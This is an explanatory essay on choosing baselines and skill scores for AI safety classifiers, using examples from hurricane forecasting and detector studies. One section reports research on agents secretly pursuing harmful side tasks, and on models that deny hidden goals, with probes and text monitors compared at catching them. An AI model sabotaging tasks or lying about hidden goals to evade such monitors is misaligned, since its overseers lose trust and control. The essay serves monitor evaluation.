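The current CLIPER5 equations come from storms up to 2004, so nobody can adjust them to suit a later season's results. The centre occasionally improves its references. Its old reference for wind speed assumed that a storm would stay over water, so in 2006 the centre introduced a version that weakens the storm whenever CLIPER5's forecast track crosses land. This lowered the reference's Atlantic errors by about 5–15% for forecasts up to three days ahead, which made the official forecasts look slightly less skilful.

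The centre also runs CLIPER5 from the storm positions that forecasters estimated at the time, rather than the corrected positions that analysts compile afterwards. The corrected positions give much smaller errors, but forecasters didn't have them, so using them would make the comparison unfair. A persistence rule for a safety classifier should similarly use only the labels that the operator had when the session began. A label that an investigator added a month later would make the rule look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

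A fixed reference helps separate a forecaster's performance from the difficulty of the season. In 2025, the centre's five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed had an average error of 20.4 knots, 50% more than in the previous five years. The reference's error rose by 90%, to 37.8 knots, so the centre's skill rose from 32% to 46%. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the storms were much harder to forecast than usual. With a safety classifier, the reference's error could also rise for another reason. A fixed keyword list gets worse when users change their vocabulary, which would raise the classifier's skill even if the classifier had not improved. Publishing both raw scores alongside the skill would at least show that the reference's performance had changed.

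Critics have argued that the centre's references are poor measures of difficulty, and that a consensus of forecasting models would be a better baseline for judging forecasters. The centre responds with an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider CLIPER5 suitable, though imperfect, for measuring difficulty over a season or longer, and probably less useful for a single storm.

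The choice of reference makes a large difference. The table uses 135 Atlantic track forecasts from 2025, all for 48 hours ahead. The official average error on them was 49.2 nautical miles.

| Reference | Average error (nautical miles) | Skill of the official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 | 191.0 | 74% |
| HCCA, a weighted consensus of models | 52.5 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind's ensemble average | 41.4 | −19% |

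All three figures are correct. The 74% is good evidence that the centre's forecasts are worth having. The 6% is more relevant to whether human forecasters improve on a combination of models. The −19% means issuing DeepMind's forecast unchanged would have been more accurate in these cases.

### References for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers have a similar range of possible references, from a single number to a complete rival system.

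| Reference | What it uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | One long-run frequency | Is there any signal? |
| Base rate by product, topic or account tier | Where the session came from | Can the classifier separate cases within a group? |
| Last turn, session or account history | Earlier labels | Is it more than history? |
| Keyword list | A fixed set of terms | Does it catch more than obvious wording? |
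| Text length | A count of words or characters | Is it more than a by-product of how long the harmful examples are? |
| Bag-of-words regression | Word counts, without word order | Is it more than vocabulary? |
| Plainly prompted language model | A general model and a short instruction | Is a purpose-built classifier worth its price? |
| The monitored model's own refusals | Whether the model declined | Does it stop anything that would otherwise get through? |
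| Classifier already in service | The current system | Is it worth the switch? |

The base rates and the history rule are the closest equivalents of CLIPER5, because they ignore the content of the current session. Their performance defines zero skill. Under Murphy's principle, the preferred reference is the most accurate of them, which will often be a blend of the account's history and the base rate for its product or tier.

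A persistence baseline, which predicts that an account's next session will have the same label as its last, is often unavailable. New accounts have no last session, and most services review only a fraction of their traffic. An unreviewed session has an unknown label, so treating it as harmless would give the baseline some false labels. If the operator bans accounts after one confirmed offence, there may be no later sessions to predict. The operator could replace the missing label with the classifier's previous flag, but the baseline would then repeat the classifier's mistakes, and comparing the two would not show whether the classifier improves on predictions from an account's true history.

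Late labels are a milder problem. If each session depends only on the one before it, the correlation between sessions k steps apart is r to the power k, and the blend's skill against climatology is the square of that correlation. With r = 0.6, its skill is 0.36 if the last session's label is available, but only 0.05 if the newest label is three sessions old. Hurricane forecasters face the same decay. DeMaria and colleagues describe T-CLIPER, a newer reference that blends a storm's current motion with the typical motion for its location and time of year. The weight on the current east–west motion falls to 37% after 48 hours, and the remaining weight is on climatology.

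Keyword lists, text length and bag-of-words regression do use the current text, but only its surface features. A bag-of-words regression learns a weight for each word from labelled examples and adds up the weights of the words in a new text. If a large classifier beats a keyword list but only ties with this regression, the harmful examples in the test set probably have a distinctive vocabulary, and the result is weak evidence that the classifier would catch an attacker who uses innocent words.

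A prompted language model is a demanding reference, so a skill of zero against it can still be a good result. For example, an activation probe that only matches the prompted model saves a lot of compute. A classifier that uses more compute than the prompted model needs a clearly positive skill to justify the difference.

The model's own refusals matter because a classifier's recall includes harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose the model behind Monitor M's service already refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful sessions in each million. Monitor M flags 950 of the 1,000, so its recall is 95% whether it catches all 100 of the sessions the model would have answered or only 50 of them.

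An operator considering replacing its classifier should run the old and new ones on the same sessions. EUMeTrain includes this requirement in its definition of a skill score, and the hurricane centre compares models only on cases that all of them forecast. If the operator compares last year's figures for the old classifier with this month's for the new one, the difference may come from a change in traffic.

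### A benchmark with trivial baselines

Some benchmarks include trivial baselines in their design. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six methods of detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in 600 responses from four small language models. Its three baselines are scoring responses at random, labelling every response as hallucinated, and always choosing the majority class. The paper also specifies the results to expect from them.

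These baselines are useful because the hallucination rate varies widely between the three datasets. Cherif reports the average F1 of the six methods on each dataset, with thresholds fitted to that dataset. The last column follows from the hallucination rate and the formula for "flag everything".

| Dataset | Hallucination rate | Average F1 of the six methods | F1 of "flag everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
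| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The methods seem to do best on TruthfulQA and worst on ARC-Challenge, but ARC-Challenge is the only dataset where their average beats flagging every response. A single method may do better than these averages. ARC-Challenge also has only five hallucinated responses out of 200, so its 0.19 is very uncertain.

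A reference that scores each response with its dataset's hallucination rate would be stronger still. Its AUROC on all 600 responses together would be 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the best of the six methods. The section on pooled test sets explains why.

### Weak, strong and tuned references

The forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño show how a weak reference can make models look better than they are. *Science* reported on them under the headline "Models win big in forecasting El Niño". *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) then compared 12 models with ENSO-CLIPER, a regression on recent sea temperatures, air pressure and their trends. One of the 12, a detailed physical model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, had a typical error of 1.11 °C when forecasting six to eight months ahead. That was 46% less than the 2.06 °C for persistence, but slightly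 more than the 1.06 °C for ENSO-CLIPER. Over the whole event, none of the 12 models beat ENSO-CLIPER at any lead time up to eight months, although there were only seven forecasts per lead time.

One objection is that ENSO-CLIPER is too sophisticated to represent zero skill, since it captures how past El Niños developed. Landsea and Knaff reply that it is still simpler than many of the statistical models and all of the physical ones, and that persistence is far too easy to beat. They add that a cheap model outperformed expensive ones, whatever one calls it. For anyone deciding what to fund, that last point is enough to justify the comparison. Comparing a classifier with a bag-of-words regression is justified for the same reason, because a customer could use the regression instead, even if the developer doesn't consider it naive.

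A strong reference has the opposite problem, because a forecast can show little skill against it and still be useful. Landsea and Knaff distinguish skill from usefulness, and call a forecast useful if its typical error for the main region is below about 1 °C. Several models were useful a few months ahead without being skilful. National weather centres also correctly predicted the effects of the El Niño half a year ahead, because such events tend to last into the winter.

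A classifier with little skill against the reference can still improve the forecast when the two are combined. The monitor with a Brier score of 0.0120 has a skill of only 0.04 against the blend, but the monitor uses the session and the blend uses the account's history, so they may make different errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.0092, which is a skill of 0.27 against the blend alone. An operator who can run both should therefore compare the reference alone with the reference and the classifier together.

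Combining classifiers that give yes/no flags usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a second monitor has the same recall and false positive rate as Monitor M, and the two make independent errors. Flagging whatever either one flags would raise recall from 95% to 99.75%, but would nearly double the false positive rate, from 1% to 1.99%. Lowering Monitor M's threshold would also raise both rates, so the second monitor adds value only if the pair catches more harm than Monitor M alone would at a false positive rate of 1.99%.

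Tuning a reference on the test data can also make it unfairly strong, by an amount that depends on how much there is to tune. Calculating the base rate from 1,000 independent test cases lowers climatology's expected Brier score by only 0.1%. A bag-of-words regression fitted to the test set, with more words than test cases, might reproduce every label, and no classifier could beat it. Trying fifty keyword lists on the test set and reporting the best is a less obvious version of the same mistake.

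Fitting the reference on earlier data avoids this. Landsea and Knaff's regression used data from 1950 to 1994, so it contained no information about the El Niño on which they tested it. A classifier's developer should also have to fit the reference on earlier data, and should use the same training data for the reference and the classifier. Otherwise, a developer who compares a classifier trained on 100,000 labelled sessions with a keyword list written in a minute may mostly be measuring the value of the labels.

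## What happens when safety detectors are compared with cheap alternatives

Several research teams have compared detectors with baselines such as text length, a simpler probe or a prompted language model. The results vary widely, partly because the teams put very different amounts of work into their baselines. Most teams report AUROC, so the perfect score in the skill formula is 1.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

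*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates methods of detecting hallucinations in the answers that two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave to questions from three datasets. Some of these methods are elaborate, such as semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The paper's simple baselines are the length of one answer, the average length of ten answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the three datasets, with GPT-4o mini judging which answers were wrong.

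| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore (consistency of internal activations across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank (spread of internal activations) | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
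| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy beat every length statistic on both models, but not by much. Its skill against average length is 0.19 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral. Using the best length statistic for each model would cut the Llama figure to 0.09, although that amounts to tuning the reference on the test data. Average length also requires ten answers, so it saves little computation. The length of a single answer requires no extra computation, and semantic entropy's skill against it is 0.31 on Llama and 0.13 on Mistral.

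The paper also shows how labels can favour detectors whose scores depend on answer length. Many earlier evaluations labelled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the dataset's correct answer, was below 0.3. A long answer gets a low ROUGE score even if it is correct, because most of its words are not in the short correct answer. In one setting, every answer of more than 100 tokens scored below 0.3. EigenScore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it agrees with ROUGE partly because both depend on length. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

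Switching from ROUGE to the GPT-4o mini judge lowered many scores. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real search queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the fall by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. Because chance scores 0.5, perplexity's margin over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters. Some scores rose, including perplexity's score on Llama's trivia answers, which went from 0.733 to 0.789.

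Human annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with the judge much more than with ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so ROUGE is probably wrong less often overall than it was in this sample.

Length did even better in *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), which gave 856 chest X-rays to six AI models and asked each to describe the findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. The study counted an output as hallucinated if it invented a finding or missed a real one. Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones.

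A logistic regression on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843. A fuller model that also used the type of question, the AI model's stated confidence and the number of findings on the X-ray reached 0.858. Its skill over length is (0.858 − 0.843)/(1 − 0.843), or about 0.10. Even this overstates the skill a hospital would get, because the number of findings came from radiologists' reports, which the hospital would not have when it needed the warning.

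Length may predict hallucinations mostly because it varies with the type of question. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate was 95% for diagnoses, 87% for descriptions and 33% for yes/no questions, which also had the shortest answers. Scoring each output by the rate for its question type would give an AUROC of 0.84 on all 15,408 outputs, compared with 0.782 for length. A logistic regression on length alone should rank outputs in the same order as length, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a subset, perhaps the outputs with a readable confidence figure. Within question types, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for yes/no questions.

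Whether length is an artefact or a legitimate signal depends on why it predicts the labels. It is an artefact if the labelling rule penalizes long answers, as ROUGE does, or if length only reveals the type of question, which the operator already knows. But longer answers may also contain more errors. A long description of an X-ray makes more claims, each of which could be wrong, and a model that starts with a mistake may add further mistakes to support it. The three length statistics had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.75 when GPT-4o mini labelled the answers instead of ROUGE, so ROUGE's penalty on long answers does not fully explain the relationship.

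Answer length belongs in the comparison whether it is an artefact or a real signal. If it is an artefact, a high score for length reveals a flaw in the test set. If it is a real signal, the operator can use it with almost no extra computation, although changing the system prompt to ask for shorter answers could make length useless without making the answers more accurate.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

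A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often interpret these features, so researchers hoped that probes trained on them would learn more from limited data than probes trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar, and few had much to do with safety.

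The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The simulation is run once with five standard methods for raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and once with sparse-autoencoder probes added to those five. The difference in test scores is the value of the extra option. Under this design, adding probes that only match the existing methods earns no credit, and no one can use the test set to choose the best of many autoencoders.

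With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average improvement when training data was very scarce or classes were unequal. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations was more robust than autoencoder probes to mislabelled examples and changes in the type of text. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

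Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of the prompt, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the autoencoder probe use the whole prompt raised its win rate to 19.6%, but the probe on raw activations was still limited to the last token. The team then added a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The autoencoder probe's win rate fell to 8.7%, because much of its apparent benefit had come from using more of the text.

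Autoencoders did better in one part of the study. About a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset appeared to be wrong, according to a vote of three language models. On those examples, a single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but errors in the training labels affected the feature less. The paper also cites a study in which autoencoder probes outperformed probes that read only one token on safety-related datasets.

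### High-stakes conversations

Researchers soon began using the new reference, now called an attention probe, as a detector. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used it to detect conversations in which an AI model's response could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets, most of them written by people. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The team discarded examples that GPT-4o classed as ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than classifying real traffic.

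The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models trained for the task, and the probe used about a millionth of the computation. Larger models that were only prompted did better. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Relative to that model, the probe's skill on recall is (0.43 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or −0.27. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, precision would be 30% for the probe and 36% for the language model.

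The probe overtook the best prompted model on AUROC only after further training on samples from the test datasets' sources. Four of the six datasets had such samples, and as few as 32 of them improved the probe. McKenzie and colleagues call these deployment samples because an operator could collect similar ones from its own traffic. They did not use the samples with the language models they had trained for the task, and they acknowledge this limitation. A few deployment samples can therefore make a low-compute probe competitive, but the result does not show that a probe gains more from them than a language model would.

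For every language model except the strongest, combining it with the probe could outperform either one alone. The team ran the probe on every case, sent the ones with middling scores to the language model, and averaged the two scores for these. With one 8-billion-parameter model, sending 40% of the cases matched the performance of running the model on all of them.

### Deception and sabotage

Deception probes had a mixed record against text monitors until at least mid-2026. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. It also lists failures. In one study, probes and similar tools did not help an AI agent audit other models. In another, by Cooney and colleagues, probes were ineffective at detecting models that deny having a hidden goal.

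Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the AI model said something it knew to be false. Most were artificial conversations, and very few came from the models under test. The team then tested its probes on agents with secret instructions to complete a harmful side task alongside their main one. After each action, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

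On the first set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On the second, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These small differences correspond to a skill against the monitor of 0.43 on SHADE-Arena and 0.17 on BashArena. The advantage is clearer at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, on the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for a monitor using Kimi K3, a strong open-weight language model.

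The complexity of the probe also mattered, at least on one model. When the agent was Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while probes that combined information from many tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.98, a skill of about 0.8 over the linear probes. On the other large models, the AUROCs of all four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other.

These results do not establish that probes beat every text monitor. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, because the team expects that reasoning may be less informative in the future. A monitor that read the reasoning might have done better. The team also tried three commercial models as monitors, but these performed poorly because their providers' filters blocked many requests. The team tailored the question asked after each action to the environment, and in BashArena the question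 was directly about a hidden side task.

Probes have a more basic advantage when the text doesn't contain the evidence. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other, so a monitor that read only the denial could not have distinguished them. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Probes also detected false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive topics, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A text monitor built on a similar model might repeat the same falsehoods.

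Another simple baseline requires no probe or training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured the probability it assigned to "no" relative to "yes". Across eight models with hidden goals, this self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. On the sabotage tasks, though, the best probes flagged more harmful steps than the self-report at a false positive rate of 1%.

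### Cyber misuse

The most detailed comparison so far is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI. The team built a probe that reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation within a longer session, and compared it with a simpler probe, which scores each token separately, and with language models that read the text.

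The team set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The test results depend heavily on whether the detector has to find the harmful chunks or only the sessions that contain them.

| Detector | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
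| Simpler probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The new probe found far more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3, with some increase in false alarms. Finding harmful chunks matters if the operator wants to stop an agent as soon as it begins to do harm. For finding harmful sessions, the differences are about the size of the sampling error, and the simpler probe would have done nearly as well. But at a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the new probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 75.7% for the simpler probe and 73.3% for the best of three text classifiers.

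On isolated requests, the text classifiers did better than the new probe at low false positive rates. The team tested the detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, using partial AUROC rescaled so that chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best text classifier scored 0.893 and the probe 0.867, which gives the probe a skill of −0.24. The probe also flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from SWE-chat, while the text classifiers each flagged zero to three. This second comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of detector scored the sessions using different procedures.

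The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of its labels. A language model produced the labels by working through a series of policy questions, with several calls for each chunk. The probe learned from a million of these labels, whereas the text classifiers had a written policy and a single call. A language model trained on the same labels would be a fairer test of whether activations are more useful than text. It would take more compute to run than the probe, which reduced the service's output by only 0.6% when it ran on its own graphics chip.

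### A placebo for safety forecasts

Some guardrails forecast what would happen if an agent took its next action. If the predicted outcome is dangerous, the guardrail blocks the action, returns an explanation of the risk and prompts the agent to try something else. Any improvement in safety might come from the content of the forecast or from the interruption. Medical trials separate such effects with a placebo, a dummy treatment that resembles the real one.

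Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of altered forecast on agents doing office-style computer tasks (*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, 2026). They scored how well the agents stayed within safety limits and how much of each task they completed, both out of 100. The table shows the results for an agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

| Guardrail | Safety adherence | Task completion |
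|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Real blocking decisions with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety adherence by 3.46 points compared with real forecasts and lowered its task completion by 10.49 points. Its safety score therefore did not depend on useful explanations, although its task completion did. The guardrail still used the real forecast to decide which actions to block, so the improvement over no guardrail may well depend on accurate predictions.

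Inverting the forecasts also reversed the blocking decisions. This produced the highest safety score in the table, but the agent completed very little. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, inversion scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion. An agent that does almost nothing rarely breaks a rule, so a guardrail that blocks everything would probably score well if judged only on safety adherence, just as a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall.

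A stricter placebo would block the same share of actions as the real guardrail but choose them at random. The Heidke score uses the same kind of reference, a random forecaster. If random blocking improved safety as much as the real guardrail did, the guardrail's forecasts would have no demonstrated value.

The results for Gemini are more favourable to real forecasts. Irrelevant explanations lowered both its safety and task completion. Gemini evidently benefited from accurate information. Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment gave it a safety score of 82.4, compared with 72.2 for ordinary forecasts, and slightly improved its task completion. Mandatory forecasts also raised safety adherence for all four agents on the office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points over no guardrail, but used about six times as many tokens. The effects were mixed on the second benchmark, which consists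 of household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves, which covered up to six actions, starting with the one under consideration. As the models forecast further ahead, several kept relatively stable accuracy, but their recall of risky actions fell sharply. A model that predicts "no risk" more often at longer range would produce this pattern, because most actions are safe.

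A persistence reference would repeat the first judgement for every later action. Suppose 10% of actions are risky, and the labels of consecutive actions have a correlation of 0.5 that decays as in the previous section. If the first judgement is correct, persistence would have 91% accuracy and 55% recall one action later, and 83% accuracy and 13% recall five actions later. A "never risky" reference would have 90% accuracy and 0% recall at any horizon. A model with 90% accuracy and 30% recall five actions ahead would therefore improve on both references, despite its low recall. With recall of 13% or lower, it would find no more of the risky actions at that horizon than repeating the first judgement would.

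### Where the complex methods won

The skill formula puts the AUROC comparisons on a common scale, although the scores come from different tasks. The two cyber rows use partial AUROC, rescaled as in the test on isolated requests.

| Detector | Cheaper or simpler reference | Reference's score | Detector's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-and-layer probes, sabotage by Kimi K3 | Linear probes | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
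| Cyber probe, harmful chunks | Kimi K3 reading the text | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.47 |
| Cyber probe, harmful chunks | Simpler probe | 0.835 | 0.884 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama | Average answer length | 0.721 | 0.773 | 0.19 |
| Fuller model, chest X-rays | Answer length | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral | Average answer length | 0.713 | 0.732 | 0.07 |

Detectors most clearly outperformed the reference when they had relevant information that it lacked. A linear probe at the last token cannot combine evidence from many tokens, and a text monitor cannot detect whether a model believes its own denial. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder only re-expresses activations that the ordinary probe already uses. The fuller X-ray model had extra information, but much of it overlapped with answer length, which depends largely on the type of question.

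The benefit of a more complex detector also depends on the required output. Recognising that a long session contains some harm is easier than finding the harmful step, because the detector has many chances to flag something suspicious. The cyber probe's extra complexity helped more with finding the step. An operator who only sends whole sessions to human reviewers might reasonably choose the simpler probe.

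Similarity between the training data and the test explains some of the other differences. The cyber probe did best on long sessions like those in its training data and lost its lead on isolated requests. The high-stakes probe overtook the strongest competing method only when its training included samples from the same sources as the test datasets. The deception probes are an exception, since they beat text monitors on sabotage tasks that were very different from their training transcripts. Their training set was unusually large and varied, and their performance was still improving when the team ran out of data.

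The amount of training data can also determine whether a complex design is worth building. Alfano and colleagues trained their new, more complex probe and the simpler one on increasing numbers of labelled chunks. The two performed about equally well with 10,000 chunks, but the new probe improved more with additional data.

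## Scoring probabilities when harmful cases are rare

Most of the comparisons so far used AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the cases. Halving all of a detector's scores would not change its AUROC. But an operator who sends every session with more than a 5% chance of harm to a reviewer needs accurate probabilities, which a different family of metrics tests.

### Proper scoring rules

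A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. According to *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), meteorologists call a gap between belief and forecast "hedging", and proper scores discourage it.

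Absolute error is an improper scoring rule, because stating the true probability doesn't always minimize the expected error. If a session has a 10% chance of harm, stating 10% gives an expected absolute error of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while stating 0% gives only 0.10. Stating 0% minimizes the expected error whenever the true chance is below 50%, so a developer who used absolute error to tune a classifier for rare harm would push all its probabilities towards zero.

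The Brier score uses the squared difference instead. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected score is:

**q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²**

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second is smallest when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln p for a harmful case and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Machine-learning papers call it log loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and lower is again better. Its expected value is:

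**−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)**

The slope of this expression is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The minimum is therefore at p = q, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

Developers use scores to choose a classifier's parameters and to choose between models, and an improper score can lead them to the wrong choice. For this reason, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper scores are preferable even when there is no human forecaster who might hedge. Earthquake researchers, for example, have ranked forecasting models with a gambling score, which treats the models' forecasts as bets against one another. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper in general, and that the direction of its bias depends on which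 models are compared.

### Raw scores at low base rates

On Monitor M's service, a constant forecast of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999. That looks nearly perfect, although the forecast does not use the content of any session. On a balanced test set, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A Brier score of 0.01 would therefore be excellent on the balanced set but about ten times worse than the constant forecast's score in deployment. MET's manual warns that forecasts of rare events can have a good Brier score without any skill.

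The Brier skill score solves this by dividing by the reference's score:

**Brier skill score = 1 − (classifier's Brier score / reference's Brier score)**

The same formula works for the logarithmic score, on which the constant forecast scores 0.0079 in deployment and 0.69 on balanced data. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a normalised logarithmic score of this kind, on which climatology scores zero. Some papers, including *RCProb* (2026), add the squared errors for both outcomes, "harmful" and "harmless". This doubles every Brier score but leaves the skill unchanged, because skill is a ratio.

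### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973, Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the cases by stated probability, and let group k contain a share wₖ of all cases, with stated probability pₖ and observed frequency of harm oₖ. With a base rate of π:

**Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − π)² + π(1 − π)**

The first term is the calibration error, which meteorologists call "reliability" even though lower is better. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' actual rates of harm differ from the base rate. The third is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and equals climatology's Brier score. Dividing by it gives the skill against climatology:

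**Brier skill score = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty**

A classifier therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. The constant forecast has zero for both.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) used this decomposition to compare ways of estimating whether a small language model's answers were correct. The methods included a linear probe on the model's activations and asking the model for its confidence. About 81% of the 10,705 answers were correct.

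| Method | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | not applicable |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.88, but its Brier score was no better than the constant's because its calibration error offset its resolution. Alves and Vermeersch then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities without changing their order. This removed nearly all the calibration error and raised the probe's skill from about 0 to about 0.4. Rescaling barely improved the model's own confidence, which lacked resolution, because rescaling cannot add any.

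The probe was miscalibrated partly because its training gave correct answers less weight, as they were the majority. This has much the same effect as training on data with a different base rate. Safety classifiers often have the same problem, because developers tend to train and test them on data with a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic.

### Monitor M at two base rates

Monitor M only flags or passes a session, but a developer can convert each result into a probability that the session is harmful. On a balanced test set, 99.0% of flagged sessions and 4.8% of passed sessions are harmful, so the calibrated probabilities there are 0.990 and 0.048. The table shows how these probabilities perform on the test set and in deployment, and the effect of correcting them for the base rate in deployment.

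| | Balanced test set | Deployment, same probabilities | Deployment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if flagged | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.087 |
| Probability if not flagged | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.00005 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0112 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.221 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.0121 | 0.00092 |
| Brier skill score | 0.89 | −11 | 0.08 |
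| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The balanced probabilities give an average chance of harm in deployment of 5.8%, which is 58 times the true rate. Their skill is −11, worse than the −9 that Monitor M would get if each flag were treated as a 100% chance of harm and each pass as a 0% chance. Most of the difference comes from giving a 4.8% chance of harm to nearly a million harmless sessions.

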